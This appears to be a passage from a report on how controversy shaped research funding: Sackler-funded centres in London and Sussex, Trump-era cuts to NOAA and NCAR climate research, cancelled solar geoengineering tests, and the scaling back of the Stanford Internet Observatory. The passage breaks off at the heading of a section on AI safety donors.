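The Sackler Institute for Translational Neurodevelopment opened at King's College London in 2013 to study how conditions such as autism, epilepsy and Down syndrome develop over a lifetime. It had 22 doctoral students. King's received £2 million for this research in 2019, £250,000 in 2020 and another £750,000 that Roar News, the university's student newspaper, dates to 2022. Roar credits all three gifts to the Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation, but The Big Issue traced the £250,000 to a separate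 family charity, the Sackler Trust, and found the £750,000 among the family's 2021 donations.

King's accepted the last £1 million after London's museums had started refusing Sackler money. The gift became public in October 2022. In *Publication of Sackler family accounts* (2022), King's College London called it "a final extension of existing funding" and said it planned no more applications. It renamed the institute the following year. King's and the foundation said they had "mutually agreed" that the research would no longer carry the Sackler name, because the funding had ended. King's removed the name after using the money, although Roar's headline says that it cut ties.

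What happened to the research is harder to establish. King's College London did not say who would fund it next, or how many of the students and staff stayed. It still lists a center for neurodevelopmental disorders backed by the British government's Medical Research Council, so the subject clearly survives there, but that center may have no connection to the old institute. Comparing the institute's 2021 staff and grants with where the same people worked in 2025 would show what happened to the research.

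### Consciousness research at Sussex

The record is better for the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science, which the University of Sussex opened in April 2010 with a gift from the same foundation. In its first decade, the centre supported ten doctoral students and its researchers published more than 400 papers, according to Brighton and Sussex Medical School's *A decade of consciousness science at Sussex* (2020). The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychiatrist Hugo Critchley co-directed it.

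The University of Sussex announced that in April 2021 Seth won a €2.43 million grant from the European Research Council, a public funder, to study how conscious experience depends on the brain. The center therefore had a large new source of money before it dropped its old name and became the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science in 2022. In *positions available in consciousness research*, Seth advertised five jobs and studentships for 2024. The grant would pay for two postdocs and two doctoral students, and the university would pay for a third student.

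The university also made the center one of its 12 Centres of Excellence and offers one dedicated doctoral studentship a year. This matches the earlier rate of ten students in ten years, so the center's own training program appears to be about as large as it was under the Sackler name.

The leadership only partly changed. Seth is still the director, but the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science's *Our research* does not list Critchley in the core team. The centre's four deputy directors come from informatics, psychology, philosophy and the medical school.

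The center's emphasis may have changed too. The University of Sussex's web page for the old center, *Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science*, gives equal standing to basic science and to work on new treatments for psychiatric and brain-injured patients. The new center's stated aim is the "scientific and philosophical understanding of consciousness", with medicine as one of several beneficiaries. Its website also has a call for abstracts on AI consciousness and ethics.

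The new money could explain some of this, since the jobs on Seth's grant were all for basic research on perception. But Critchley's departure from the leadership could also have weakened the clinical side, and interest in AI consciousness has grown in many places that never received a Sackler gift. A web page is also an imperfect guide to what people study, so counting the center's clinical papers before and after 2022 would be a better test.

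### Why the research survived

The research topics themselves were not controversial, so the European Research Council could fund Seth without taking on the Sacklers' reputation. A new funder of gun research in 1997, by contrast, would have been drawn into the political fight over it. The uncontroversial topic also made renaming easy for Sussex, which only had to delete a surname. Its new title describes the research as well as the old one did, whereas the sex researchers who deleted "sex workers" from their proposals had to obscure what they studied.

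Timing also helped. Oxford had not received a gift for four years when it removed the name, and King's waited until its grant had run out, so neither had to dismiss anyone halfway through a project. The Academy's endowment was permanent and should have been the most secure of these gifts, but it is the one that stopped funding its original purposes. The slowest institutions lost the least research money, but they endured years of bad publicity to keep it.

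All four recipients were also large institutions with other income. A small charity that relied on the family to pay its staff might have closed, and would have been less likely to attract press coverage.

These cases also leave out the research that the family would otherwise have funded after 2019. The Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation's *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2024) records £28 million in funds at the end of that year but only about £499,000 in new grants, of which £479,000 went to a single child development charity. The foundation earned more from bank interest alone than it gave away. Five years earlier, it had given £2 million to King's. The trustees don't explain the low spending. They may have chosen to give less, or found few institutions willing to accept their money.

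The Sackler Trust has since resumed its British giving. Its largest grant in 2024 was £1 million to the charity of a London hospital trust. The Sackler Trust removed the charity's name from its revised accounts, which refer to protecting recipients from "serious prejudice", according to Civil Society's *Sackler Trust redacts health charity’s name from accounts after £1m grant* (2026). Under the Purdue settlement, family members are also agreeing not to have institutions named after them in return for gifts, the Associated Press (2025) reported. New Sackler money may therefore reach research without the family's name attached. This protects recipients as long as the source stays secret, but makes it harder for outsiders to spot the kind of conflict that the Academy's members complained about.

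## Climate science and solar geoengineering

When universities took the Sackler name off their research centers, the research continued because hardly anyone objected to it. Climate research, by contrast, is itself contested, and the pressure now comes from opposite political directions. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to end much of the federal government's climate research. Environmental and Indigenous groups have campaigned against outdoor tests of *solar geoengineering*, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space.

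### NOAA's research office

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs much of the government's climate research. Its Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research oversees 10 laboratories and 16 institutes based at 80 universities, according to E&E News' *House panel protects NOAA labs, research from Trump cuts*. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed closing this office, which had a budget of $668 million, and moving only some of its work elsewhere. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, had recommended this on the grounds that the office was "the source of much of NOAA's climate alarmism", according to Inside Climate News' *Can Bipartisan Support in Congress Save NOAA From White House Cuts?*

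Congress kept NOAA's research office. The final law gave the agency $6.17 billion, about the same as the year before, according to Physics Today, but moved most of the office's weather research to the National Weather Service, as the president had asked. KTVZ put the office's budget at $634 million shortly before the law passed. Lawmakers also appear to have fully funded the regional climate centers and Sea Grant, a network of university programs on coasts and lakes, according to Balanced Weather.

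In its 2027 budget, the White House again proposed closing NOAA's research office and cutting the agency's funding by $1.6 billion, about a quarter, McKenzie (2026) reported. Some of the office's programs would move to other parts of NOAA, but climate research and data, the laboratories and institutes, and Sea Grant would end, according to Legis1. Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that the National Weather Service would get $8 million more.

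Saving Seafood (2026) reported that NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told a House committee the cuts would not curtail the agency's research projects, though the White House had said they would target climate work. The two statements seem hard to reconcile. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the closure.

In both years the administration treated weather research more gently than climate research. The two fields share many satellites, instruments and equations, so some climate scientists may be able to continue working under the weather service. They would probably have to shift some of their time from long-term climate research to short-term storm forecasting.

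### The National Center for Atmospheric Research

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a Colorado laboratory that a consortium of 129 universities manages for the National Science Foundation. *Trump administration moves to dismantle national climate research lab in Colorado* (Daly and Bryan, 2025) quotes the White House budget director, Russell Vought, calling the center "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". According to E&E News' *Trump team ‘breaking up’ top climate research center*, a White House official said that the foundation would end the center's "Green New Scam research activities" but move "vital functions" such as weather modeling and supercomputing elsewhere.

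Congress did less for NCAR than for NOAA's research office, partly because the two are funded differently. The office has its own line in the federal budget. NCAR gets its basic support from the National Science Foundation's general budget, according to Skeptical Science's *The future of NCAR remains highly uncertain*, so Congress could protect the foundation without protecting the center. A Colorado representative tried to add a guarantee for the center, but the House Rules Committee voted it down. AIP reported that the state's two senators had also tried and failed to secure full funding for the center by holding up a deal on five spending bills.

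By March 2026, the University of Oklahoma and a NOAA contractor were among the bidders to run NCAR, according to Eos. On June 1, a judge temporarily blocked the transfer of one of its major components. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, according to court filings, government staff had discussed in detail which programs to "defend" and which to close or transfer, without considering the public's views.

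A scientist interviewed for WBHM's *Scientists push back on Trump plan* expected that closing the center would not immediately affect weather forecasts but would slowly reduce scientists' ability to make further progress. That probably makes the center easier to cut, since voters are unlikely to notice forecasts that fail to improve.

### Grants before laboratories

An administration can stop a grant with a letter, but closing a federal laboratory requires a budget, new contracts and often a victory in court, so the cuts began with grants. In March 2025 the NIH decided to stop funding new research on the health effects of climate change, months before Congress took up the dispute over NOAA's laboratories.

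The Department of Energy also cancelled hundreds of clean-energy grants in 2025, saying the funding "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities." Congress later limited the department's power to end grants for that reason in the 2026 spending law, according to Physics Today.

Private money filled some small gaps. In May 2025 NOAA stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. The nonprofit Climate Central revived it that October, with the scientist who had run it at NOAA. A database needs only a few staff, but replacing NOAA's research office would cost a donor more than $600 million a year. Other private donors pulled back. Bill Gates's climate organization, Breakthrough Energy, laid off dozens of people in March 2025, mostly from its policy and advocacy teams rather than scientific work.

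The same political setbacks have pushed some philanthropists toward solar geoengineering. Joshua Elliott, chief scientist at the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, said that existing climate efforts could no longer lead to a safe future and called Trump's second election "such a nail in the coffin", according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). In October 2026, Elliott's initiative brought more than 250 people to Reykjavik for a three-day meeting on deliberately intervening in the climate, which most scientists and policymakers would not have dared to discuss a few years earlier.

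### Harvard's balloon experiment

The most studied kind of solar geoengineering is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, spreading tiny reflective particles high in the atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Most research on solar geoengineering uses computer models. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed an outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would carry a 600-kilogram payload to about 20 kilometers and release a small amount of calcium carbonate or a similar material. Propellers would then steer the equipment back through the plume so it could measure how the particles behaved.

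Private donors paid for much of the work. SCoPEx received money from Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program, which opened in 2017, according to the Salata Institute's *The Harvard Solar Geoengineering Research Program*. The program's founding funders included Bill Gates, the Hewlett and Sloan foundations, and Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $2.5 million grant over five years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2019, Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on whether and how SCoPEx should go ahead.

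The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would test only steering, power and communications, and would release nothing. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the experiment, called the flight fairly standard and cited an estimate of more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organizers cancel the flight. In a letter, summarized in the Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society.

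In a later petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the Saami Council accepted that the planned particle release from the balloon might have little or no effect on the surroundings. It objected to the tests as "a first step towards legitimizing" a technology it considered the opposite of respect for nature. Harvard's assurances about safety did not address this objection.

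At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The Saami Council described this as a joint decision with Harvard. The research team said it fully supported its advisory committee's recommendation to suspend flights until the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, had been able to join the discussion. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview by the information service SRM360, attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government, perhaps because the corporation is state-owned. The accounts from the people involved are more convincing, and none mentions a donor backing out.

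SCoPEx never made its planned flights. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the team suspended work in August 2023, and its leader, Frank Keutsch, formally gave up the experiment in March 2024. Keutsch said it was time to "focus on other innovative research avenues" and that the equipment could be used for unrelated stratospheric research, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

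It is unclear how much the protests influenced that final decision. The project had also struggled to find a balloon operator during the pandemic, and its engineers thought they might need several test flights before the experiment. But opposition clearly helped stop the Kiruna flight, and the project never recovered. Harvard's donor-funded geoengineering program continued without SCoPEx, so the project's end was not a case of funders withdrawing.

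Gernot Wagner, who had helped lead that program, warned that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). One company, Make Sunsets, does sell unverified "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulfur dioxide. But it made its first releases in Mexico in 2022, before Harvard gave up SCoPEx, so Harvard's withdrawal can't have caused them.

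### The sea-salt test in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening would make low clouds over the ocean more reflective by spraying them with tiny particles of sea salt. On April 2, 2024, University of Washington researchers began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier and museum in Alameda, California. It was the first outdoor test of such a device in the United States, according to Urban@UW. The researchers sprayed across the flight deck and did not try to change any clouds. The funders included the nonprofit SilverLining (The Maritime Executive, *City of Alameda Halts Climate Tech Experiment Aboard a WWII Carrier*, 2024).

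The city, which is the museum's landlord, told them to stop about a month later. It cited health concerns and said the experiment violated the museum's lease. The city's experts then found that the spray posed little or no risk, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, and city staff recommended letting the study continue, perhaps with air monitors. The council still voted unanimously in June to end the experiment.

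The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives mostly procedural reasons. The researchers had not notified the city or the public before starting, and had not approached the regional air and water regulators. Council members also wanted more analysis of the health effects and worried about how close the spraying was to the public, especially young people.

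Better preparation might have answered most of Alameda's complaints, but it would not have satisfied the Saami Council, which said there were no acceptable reasons for carrying out SCoPEx "in Sweden or elsewhere".

### The case against outdoor tests

Opponents have substantial reasons to fear solar geoengineering. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026), in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, set out many of them for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which wants all funding for the field to end. Reflecting sunlight would mask warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. It could disrupt monsoons, and whoever controlled it would gain power over other countries' climates.

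Solar geoengineering would also be hard to stop. Particles stay in the stratosphere for about a year, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying suddenly ended, the warming it had held back would arrive much faster than it would have without the spraying, a danger known as *termination shock*.

These are reasons not to use the technology. A small test poses none of these dangers directly, so they count against testing only if research makes later use more likely. Supporters reply that research could also show that the idea doesn't work. Sanborn and Sapinski answer that no outdoor test short of full deployment could settle the most important questions, and that politicians could use small tests to build support.

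Some funders have also already decided that solar geoengineering is necessary. The technology investor Chris Sacca said in 2023 that people had "no opportunity for survival" without reflecting sunlight. A funder with that view has little reason to publicize disappointing results. Outsiders would struggle to notice the omission, because only two of the 24 philanthropic funders that Sanborn and Sapinski identified disclose what they give.

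Evidence for the opponents' worry also comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder that is paying for outdoor tests. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulated crises in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties. The players failed each time to agree on rules for stratospheric aerosol injection, and those representing states used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A role-playing exercise is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but it suggests that a test could become the first step that the Saami Council feared.

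A community or government can therefore oppose a test because it has judged the technology too dangerous, whereas the CDC moved away from gun research because it feared for its budget. Anyone who agrees that the technology is too dangerous will see the end of SCoPEx as a gain.

Some of the opposition is less well informed. Since 2023, legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification, and three states have adopted bans, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). In many of these bills, legislators confuse solar geoengineering with cloud seeding, an old method of making rain, or with the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, as SRM360 notes. Researchers cannot answer this opposition by consulting people earlier or designing a safer test.

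### The research that continued

Sanborn and Sapinski sorted the 78 research grants they found from 2020 to 2025 by method.

| Type of research | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer modeling | 50 | 64% |
| Laboratory experiments | 13 | 17% |
| Governance and ethics | 6 | 8% |
| Outdoor experiments | 5 | 6% |
| Outdoor monitoring | 4 | 5% |

Modeling would probably dominate solar geoengineering research even if nobody had ever protested, because it needs no balloon, launch site or permission from a city council. Its dominance therefore may not be the selection effect it appears to be. There were also almost no outdoor experiments from 2008 to 2021, when the whole field received only about $95 million, according to Salata Institute (2024).

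The fate of planned experiments is better evidence. SRM360, using a broad definition, counted nine outdoor projects up to 2025, three of which were cancelled. Two were SCoPEx and Alameda, and the third was a 2012 British project that would have sprayed water from a balloon through a one-kilometer hose. Campaigners opposed the British project too, but it ended because two of the researchers held a patent on related technology. Opposition therefore plausibly stopped two of the nine projects, which is a lot for such a small field.

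Those losses limit what scientists can find out. SCoPEx would have measured how particles behave in a plume. ARIA is funding an experiment that will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a sealed container and bring it all back. The experiment can show how the dust ages, but not how it would spread or clump together once released. Modelers can estimate that behavior, but they will have few outdoor measurements to check their estimates against.

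Researchers have also changed what they call the field. "Solar radiation management" began as a joke, a deliberately bureaucratic title meant to get a meeting past NASA officials who were nervous about the word "geoengineering". Many groups now prefer "climate intervention", and ARIA uses "climate cooling". Sanborn and Sapinski object that ARIA's term describes the hoped-for result rather than what anyone would do. The relabeling has had little success, since British newspapers reported ARIA's program as a plan to dim the sun.

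### Who pays for it now

While protests were stopping outdoor experiments, funding for the field grew from $19 million in 2011 to 2015 to $214 million in 2021 to 2025, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026). The table lists the ten largest funders by what they have spent so far and promised for 2026 onward.

| Funder | Spent and committed |
|---|---|
| Investors in Stardust Solutions | $75.0 million |
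| UK government | $64.2 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | $50.0 million |
| Simons Foundation | $50.0 million |
| US government | $26.5 million |
| Australian government | $22.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $16.7 million |
| LAD Climate Fund | $10.1 million |
| German government | $10.1 million |
| Bill Gates | $9.7 million |

Sanborn and Sapinski give a lower total of $128 million for 2020 to 2025, but they had no figures for private investments. Without Stardust's $75 million, SRM360's total for almost the same period would be $139 million, so the two totals are close.

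The growth is strong evidence that controversy did not frighten private donors away. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helped start Harvard's program and is still among the largest funders. More cautious donors may have stayed out all along, but there is no way to tell from grant records how many did.

The US government has become a minor funder, with only $397,000 committed from 2026 onward, compared with $49.3 million from Britain. Almost all the British money comes through ARIA, whose £56.8 million program also covers related ideas such as thickening sea ice. In Sanborn and Sapinski's data, ARIA funds all five recent outdoor experiments. Private donors had backed both SCoPEx and the Alameda test, so the riskiest work has largely moved from American philanthropy to a British government agency.

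The five experiments are at different stages, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. In one, which began in northern Canada in January 2026, researchers pump seawater onto Arctic ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice. A British project will use drones to electrically charge a patch of fog, in the winter of 2027 at the earliest. Another British team plans to spray seawater for five to ten minutes at a time, but not before 2028 and only if it gets more funding. The other two are the sealed-container experiment and a continuation of cloud-brightening work over Australia's Great Barrier Reef.

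ARIA has tried to avoid Harvard's and Washington's mistakes. Each team has to meet the local community and publish an independent environmental assessment before an outside committee reviews its plan. An experiment's effects must be fully reversible or disappear within 24 hours. Harvard's own advisory committee had urged future teams to consult people as early as possible and not to assume what would worry them. Several of its members also argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that more standardized oversight could reduce tensions. ARIA has not yet chosen a site in Britain, so nobody knows whether a community there will accept these terms.

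Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company that hopes to profit from stratospheric aerosol injection, has raised more money than any other group in the field. It has discussed outdoor tests, but according to SRM360, it was unclear as of 2025 whether it had carried any out. Campaigners could put pressure on Harvard because it announced its flight in advance and had appointed a committee to hear objections. They would find it much harder to stop a company that tells the public little about its plans.

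## Misinformation research and the Stanford Internet Observatory

Opponents of Harvard's balloon flight relied on letters and petitions, but opponents of research on online misinformation had subpoenas and lawsuits, which can cost a university millions of dollars even if it wins. The best-known case is the Stanford Internet Observatory, which lost most of its staff in 2024 and stopped tracking election rumors. In 2025, the federal government began cancelling grants for misinformation research across the country.

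### What the observatory did

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse social media and other internet services. It relied on founding grants that had nearly run out by mid-2024. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, paid separately for the observatory's academic journal, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, which first reported the cuts.

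Its most controversial project was the Election Integrity Partnership, which began in July 2020. The partners were the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. For about three months, a team made up mostly of undergraduates looked for viral rumors about voting, such as stories of ballots in dumpsters. They opened a file on each rumor and invited tips from outsiders, including both national party committees. If a post seemed to seriously break a platform's rules, they sometimes sent the file to the platform. Renée DiResta (2026), the observatory's research manager, wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time and otherwise mostly added a label.

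A smaller effort, the Virality Project, published briefings on rumors about COVID-19 vaccines so that health officials could respond to them. The observatory also studied child sexual abuse material on social media and in the data used to train AI. In April 2024 it published a report on the CyberTipline, the system through which platforms report such material. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several improvements to child safety online in the months that followed.

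### The accusation of censorship

From late 2022, conservative writers and politicians argued that the government had used universities to censor speech that it could not lawfully censor directly. Public's *Victory! Stanford Shuts Down Censorship Operation* accused the observatory of leading "mass censorship efforts for the US government". Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. According to Platformer, the committee's requests also covered students, and the committee published some of their names.

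In May 2023 America First Legal, a group run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and their partners. Its clients were Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* called the partnership's work a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

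The researchers replied that they were private individuals who could not remove anything, and that the platforms applied their own rules. DiResta also disputed the popular claim that the partnership had caused 22 million tweets to be censored. That number came from a post-election count of all the tweets spreading the most viral rumors.

The critics were right that anyone who reports a post to a company that can delete it is taking part in moderation as well as studying it. This made the partnership easier to attack than a project that only observed. But it doesn't follow that the government was behind the reports, or that a particular post was removed because of them.

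### What the courts decided

Missouri and Louisiana had already sued the Biden administration over its contacts with social media companies, in a case that at first named the researchers too. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty restricted much of the federal government from communicating with the platforms. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which strongly favors the researchers, reports that an appeals court undid most of that order and the Supreme Court threw out the rest in 2024. The Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs lacked *standing*, the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that can be traced to the defendant and that a court could remedy.

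Hines and Hoft's lawsuit failed for the same reason. Doughty dismissed it on July 1, 2026, after the plaintiffs had been able to demand internal documents. Hines appealed and lost on November 24. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reproduces much of the appeal ruling. The Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership a list of more than 200 web pages and posts, including one post by Hines. The partnership marked that post in its records as outside the project's scope. Facebook removed a different post of hers the next day, but the documents showed no communication about her between the partnership and Facebook.

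Hoft had a closer connection to the project. DiResta acknowledged that 19 of the partnership's files included Gateway Pundit content and that the researchers had sent some of them to platforms. But nothing linked those files to Twitter's suspension of Hoft's account months later.

The judges ruled on standing, so they did not decide whether reporting posts to a platform could ever violate the First Amendment. The rulings are still strong evidence against the factual claim, since after three years of litigation the plaintiffs could not connect the researchers to a single act of censorship against them.

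The states' lawsuit ended in a settlement in March 2026. The settlement bars three federal agencies for ten years from threatening to punish platforms that don't remove protected speech, according to Standing for Freedom Center's *Government Censorship Case Ends With New Limits on Agency Pressure*. It reveals little about the researchers, because it concerns government threats and the Trump administration already agreed with the plaintiffs.

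### What Stanford cut in 2024

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract, another employee's contract expired, and others on the team of eight were told to look for jobs elsewhere. Three staff remained, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Hot Air's *Stanford’s top disinformation research group collapses under pressure* (2024). The Election Integrity Partnership said on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one.

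The child safety research, the journal and an annual conference moved to Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who had been the observatory's faculty sponsor. On June 17 the Stanford Internet Observatory posted a statement that Stanford "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". The departing researchers gave a different account, which DiResta repeated much more bluntly two years later.

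| Question | Stanford's statement (2024) | Stamos and DiResta |
|---|---|---|
| Did the observatory close? | No, it continued under Hancock | Yes, Stanford "shut down" the observatory (DiResta, 2026) |
| Why did its leaders leave? | Stamos stepped back for personal reasons | DiResta lost her job because of the attacks |
| What was the main problem? | The founding grants were running out | "The combined weight of lawsuits, subpoenas, and political pressure" |
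| Did Stanford defend its researchers? | It was "deeply concerned" about the lawsuits and investigations | It did so in court but would not fight the accusations in public |

Both accounts of the main problem can be partly true. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) cites Washington Post reporting that the observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate.

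But political pressure is the more likely reason Stanford ended the election tracking and kept the child safety work. The attacks were about elections and vaccines, and a shortage of money doesn't explain why Stanford kept one project and not the other. Stanford said child safety fitted Hancock's research agenda, but its statement also listed deception among his main subjects, so election rumors would have fitted too.

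Stanford promised that staff would keep studying "psychological and media research questions" about misinformation around the 2024 election. This research is safer than tracking named accounts while people are voting.

### Why a university might give up a program that donors support

One person told the Washington Post that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees by June 2024. DiResta also wrote that Stanford spent millions on the case, but neither gave an exact figure. A team of eight probably costs a university one or two million dollars a year, so the legal bill could easily have exceeded the observatory's annual budget.

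Research grants usually pay for salaries, equipment and overheads but rarely for years of litigation, so the university has to pay the legal costs. A university may therefore decide it can't afford to accept a grant even when the donor is happy to renew it.

*What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) reports signs of this across the field. Researchers and funders told Jackson that foundations were still willing to pay for the research, but some cautious institutions had stopped raising money for it. Some academics had not published finished work because their universities said they might not be able to cover the cost of a lawsuit. Only about a dozen researchers had been sued, so this was mostly a chilling effect. Foundations had set up a fund to give researchers free legal help.

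This evidence has limits. Jackson did not name the people he interviewed, and the funders among them had an obvious interest in appearing steadfast. DiResta had no part in the article but sat on the board of the publication that ran it. Jackson's account also applies mainly to private foundations. Government funders seemed more easily frightened. In 2023, for example, the NIH shelved plans to spend $150 million on studies of health communication, which some people blamed on political pressure.

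Cutting the observatory could make new lawsuits and subpoenas less likely, but it did not end Stanford's existing legal costs, because the Hines lawsuit continued for more than two years afterwards. If legal costs drove the decision, the university must have been trying mostly to avoid future ones.

The University of Washington, Stanford's main partner in the election project, faced similar attacks. KUOW reported that the university's Center for an Informed Public nevertheless continued its misinformation research. Kate Starbird, the center's co-founder and also a defendant in the Hines case, told the House Judiciary Committee that she would have left the field if she had children.

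Starbird is a professor, whereas DiResta worked on a contract that Stanford could let expire. That difference in job security may have mattered, and so may a difference in the universities' willingness to take risks. Comparing two universities can't show which mattered more, but it does show that the attacks did not make closure inevitable.

### The National Science Foundation's cancellations

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that treated federal censorship as established fact, as DiResta (2026) noted in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*. In April the National Science Foundation (NSF) cited the order when it cancelled misinformation grants, as part of wider cuts that also hit sex research. The NSF stopped funding the whole topic, announcing that it would "not support research with the goal of combating" misinformation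 that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech.

The National Science Foundation's first round of cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, mostly on diversity and education. Nearly two dozen were about disinformation, election security and a few other technical subjects, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025).

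The newsletter Indicator tried to count the misinformation grants separately. It found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that the decision might affect, and contacted every lead researcher, 28 of whom replied. It used their answers and public posts to confirm that the agency had terminated at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was still unspent. It guessed that the true loss was four or five times larger.

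That guess was probably too high, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, later found 68 cancelled NSF grants whose abstracts mentioned misinformation or disinformation. If these had about as much unspent money on average as Indicator's 25, the total would be about $20 million.

The 68 cancelled grants were about 4 percent of the 1,752 cancellations the agency had listed by late May. But Bainbridge found only about 300 grants that had ever used either word, and most of the ones the agency didn't cancel had already ended. By these numbers, the agency cancelled at least roughly a third of the misinformation grants that were still running.

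Supporters of the cuts described this spending as a government effort to control speech. In The Free Press, Kaminsky and Rowley (2025) counted more than 800 federal grants and contracts since 2017, worth over $1.4 billion, that they said helped curb speech the government considered misinformation. Their opening example was a $683,000 award to study how misinformation on social media affects Black and Latino people's willingness to be vaccinated. The researchers planned to recruit followers of vaccine-skeptical influencers and build a tool to display the findings. Such a study could influence a platform's policies without itself removing any posts.

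Myers (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* that none of the NSF abstracts The New York Times reviewed called for censoring content. One cancelled project studied how repeating a lie makes people believe it, and another looked for ways to encourage social media users to check the sources of their posts. The computer engineer Eric Wustrow lost a grant for research on getting around censorship in China. He suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it.

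The subject had not been partisan at the NSF before. By Indicator's count, the agency awarded 174 grants mentioning misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden. Researchers can leave those words out of new proposals, but that may not help much, because the agency now also objects to the goal of the research.

### Researchers and questions in 2026

People still study many of the observatory's questions. Researchers at Clemson University tracked fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president as they spread through social media and into Google searches. They also followed the 2026 midterm elections, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. A team from Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology found that AI could help counter election misinformation as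 quickly as it spreads, according to Savat (2026) in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

Private money supports some of this work. The *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media thanks the Knight Foundation, the observatory's most prominent funder. The report describes a "difficult funding environment" and mentions that people sometimes target researchers for their work, but says the observatory "continues to thrive".

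Hancock now directs Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, which aims to advance "human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI". In April the Tech Impact and Policy Center (2026) invited proposals for that year's Trust and Safety Research Conference, so that part of the observatory's work has survived. It is less clear how much child safety research Stanford still does. At least one of the observatory's child safety researchers, Riana Pfefferkorn, had moved to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI by July 2024.

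Along with funding and politics, the loss of access to social media companies' data has changed the field. InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* describes this loss and partly blames Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022. On a podcast a few months before Stanford cut the observatory, Stamos asked Starbird whether the "golden age" of quantitative research on social media had passed. Without the data, the 2020 project would have been much harder to repeat, even at a university willing to pay every legal bill.

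## AI safety's two largest donors: FTX and Good Ventures

After the lawsuits began, foundations said they were ready to keep funding misinformation research, and most of the hesitation came from universities. In AI safety, the trouble came from the donors. FTX, one of the field's two largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022. Good Ventures, the other, stopped funding several subjects and most work tied to one community in June 2024.

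### The FTX Future Fund

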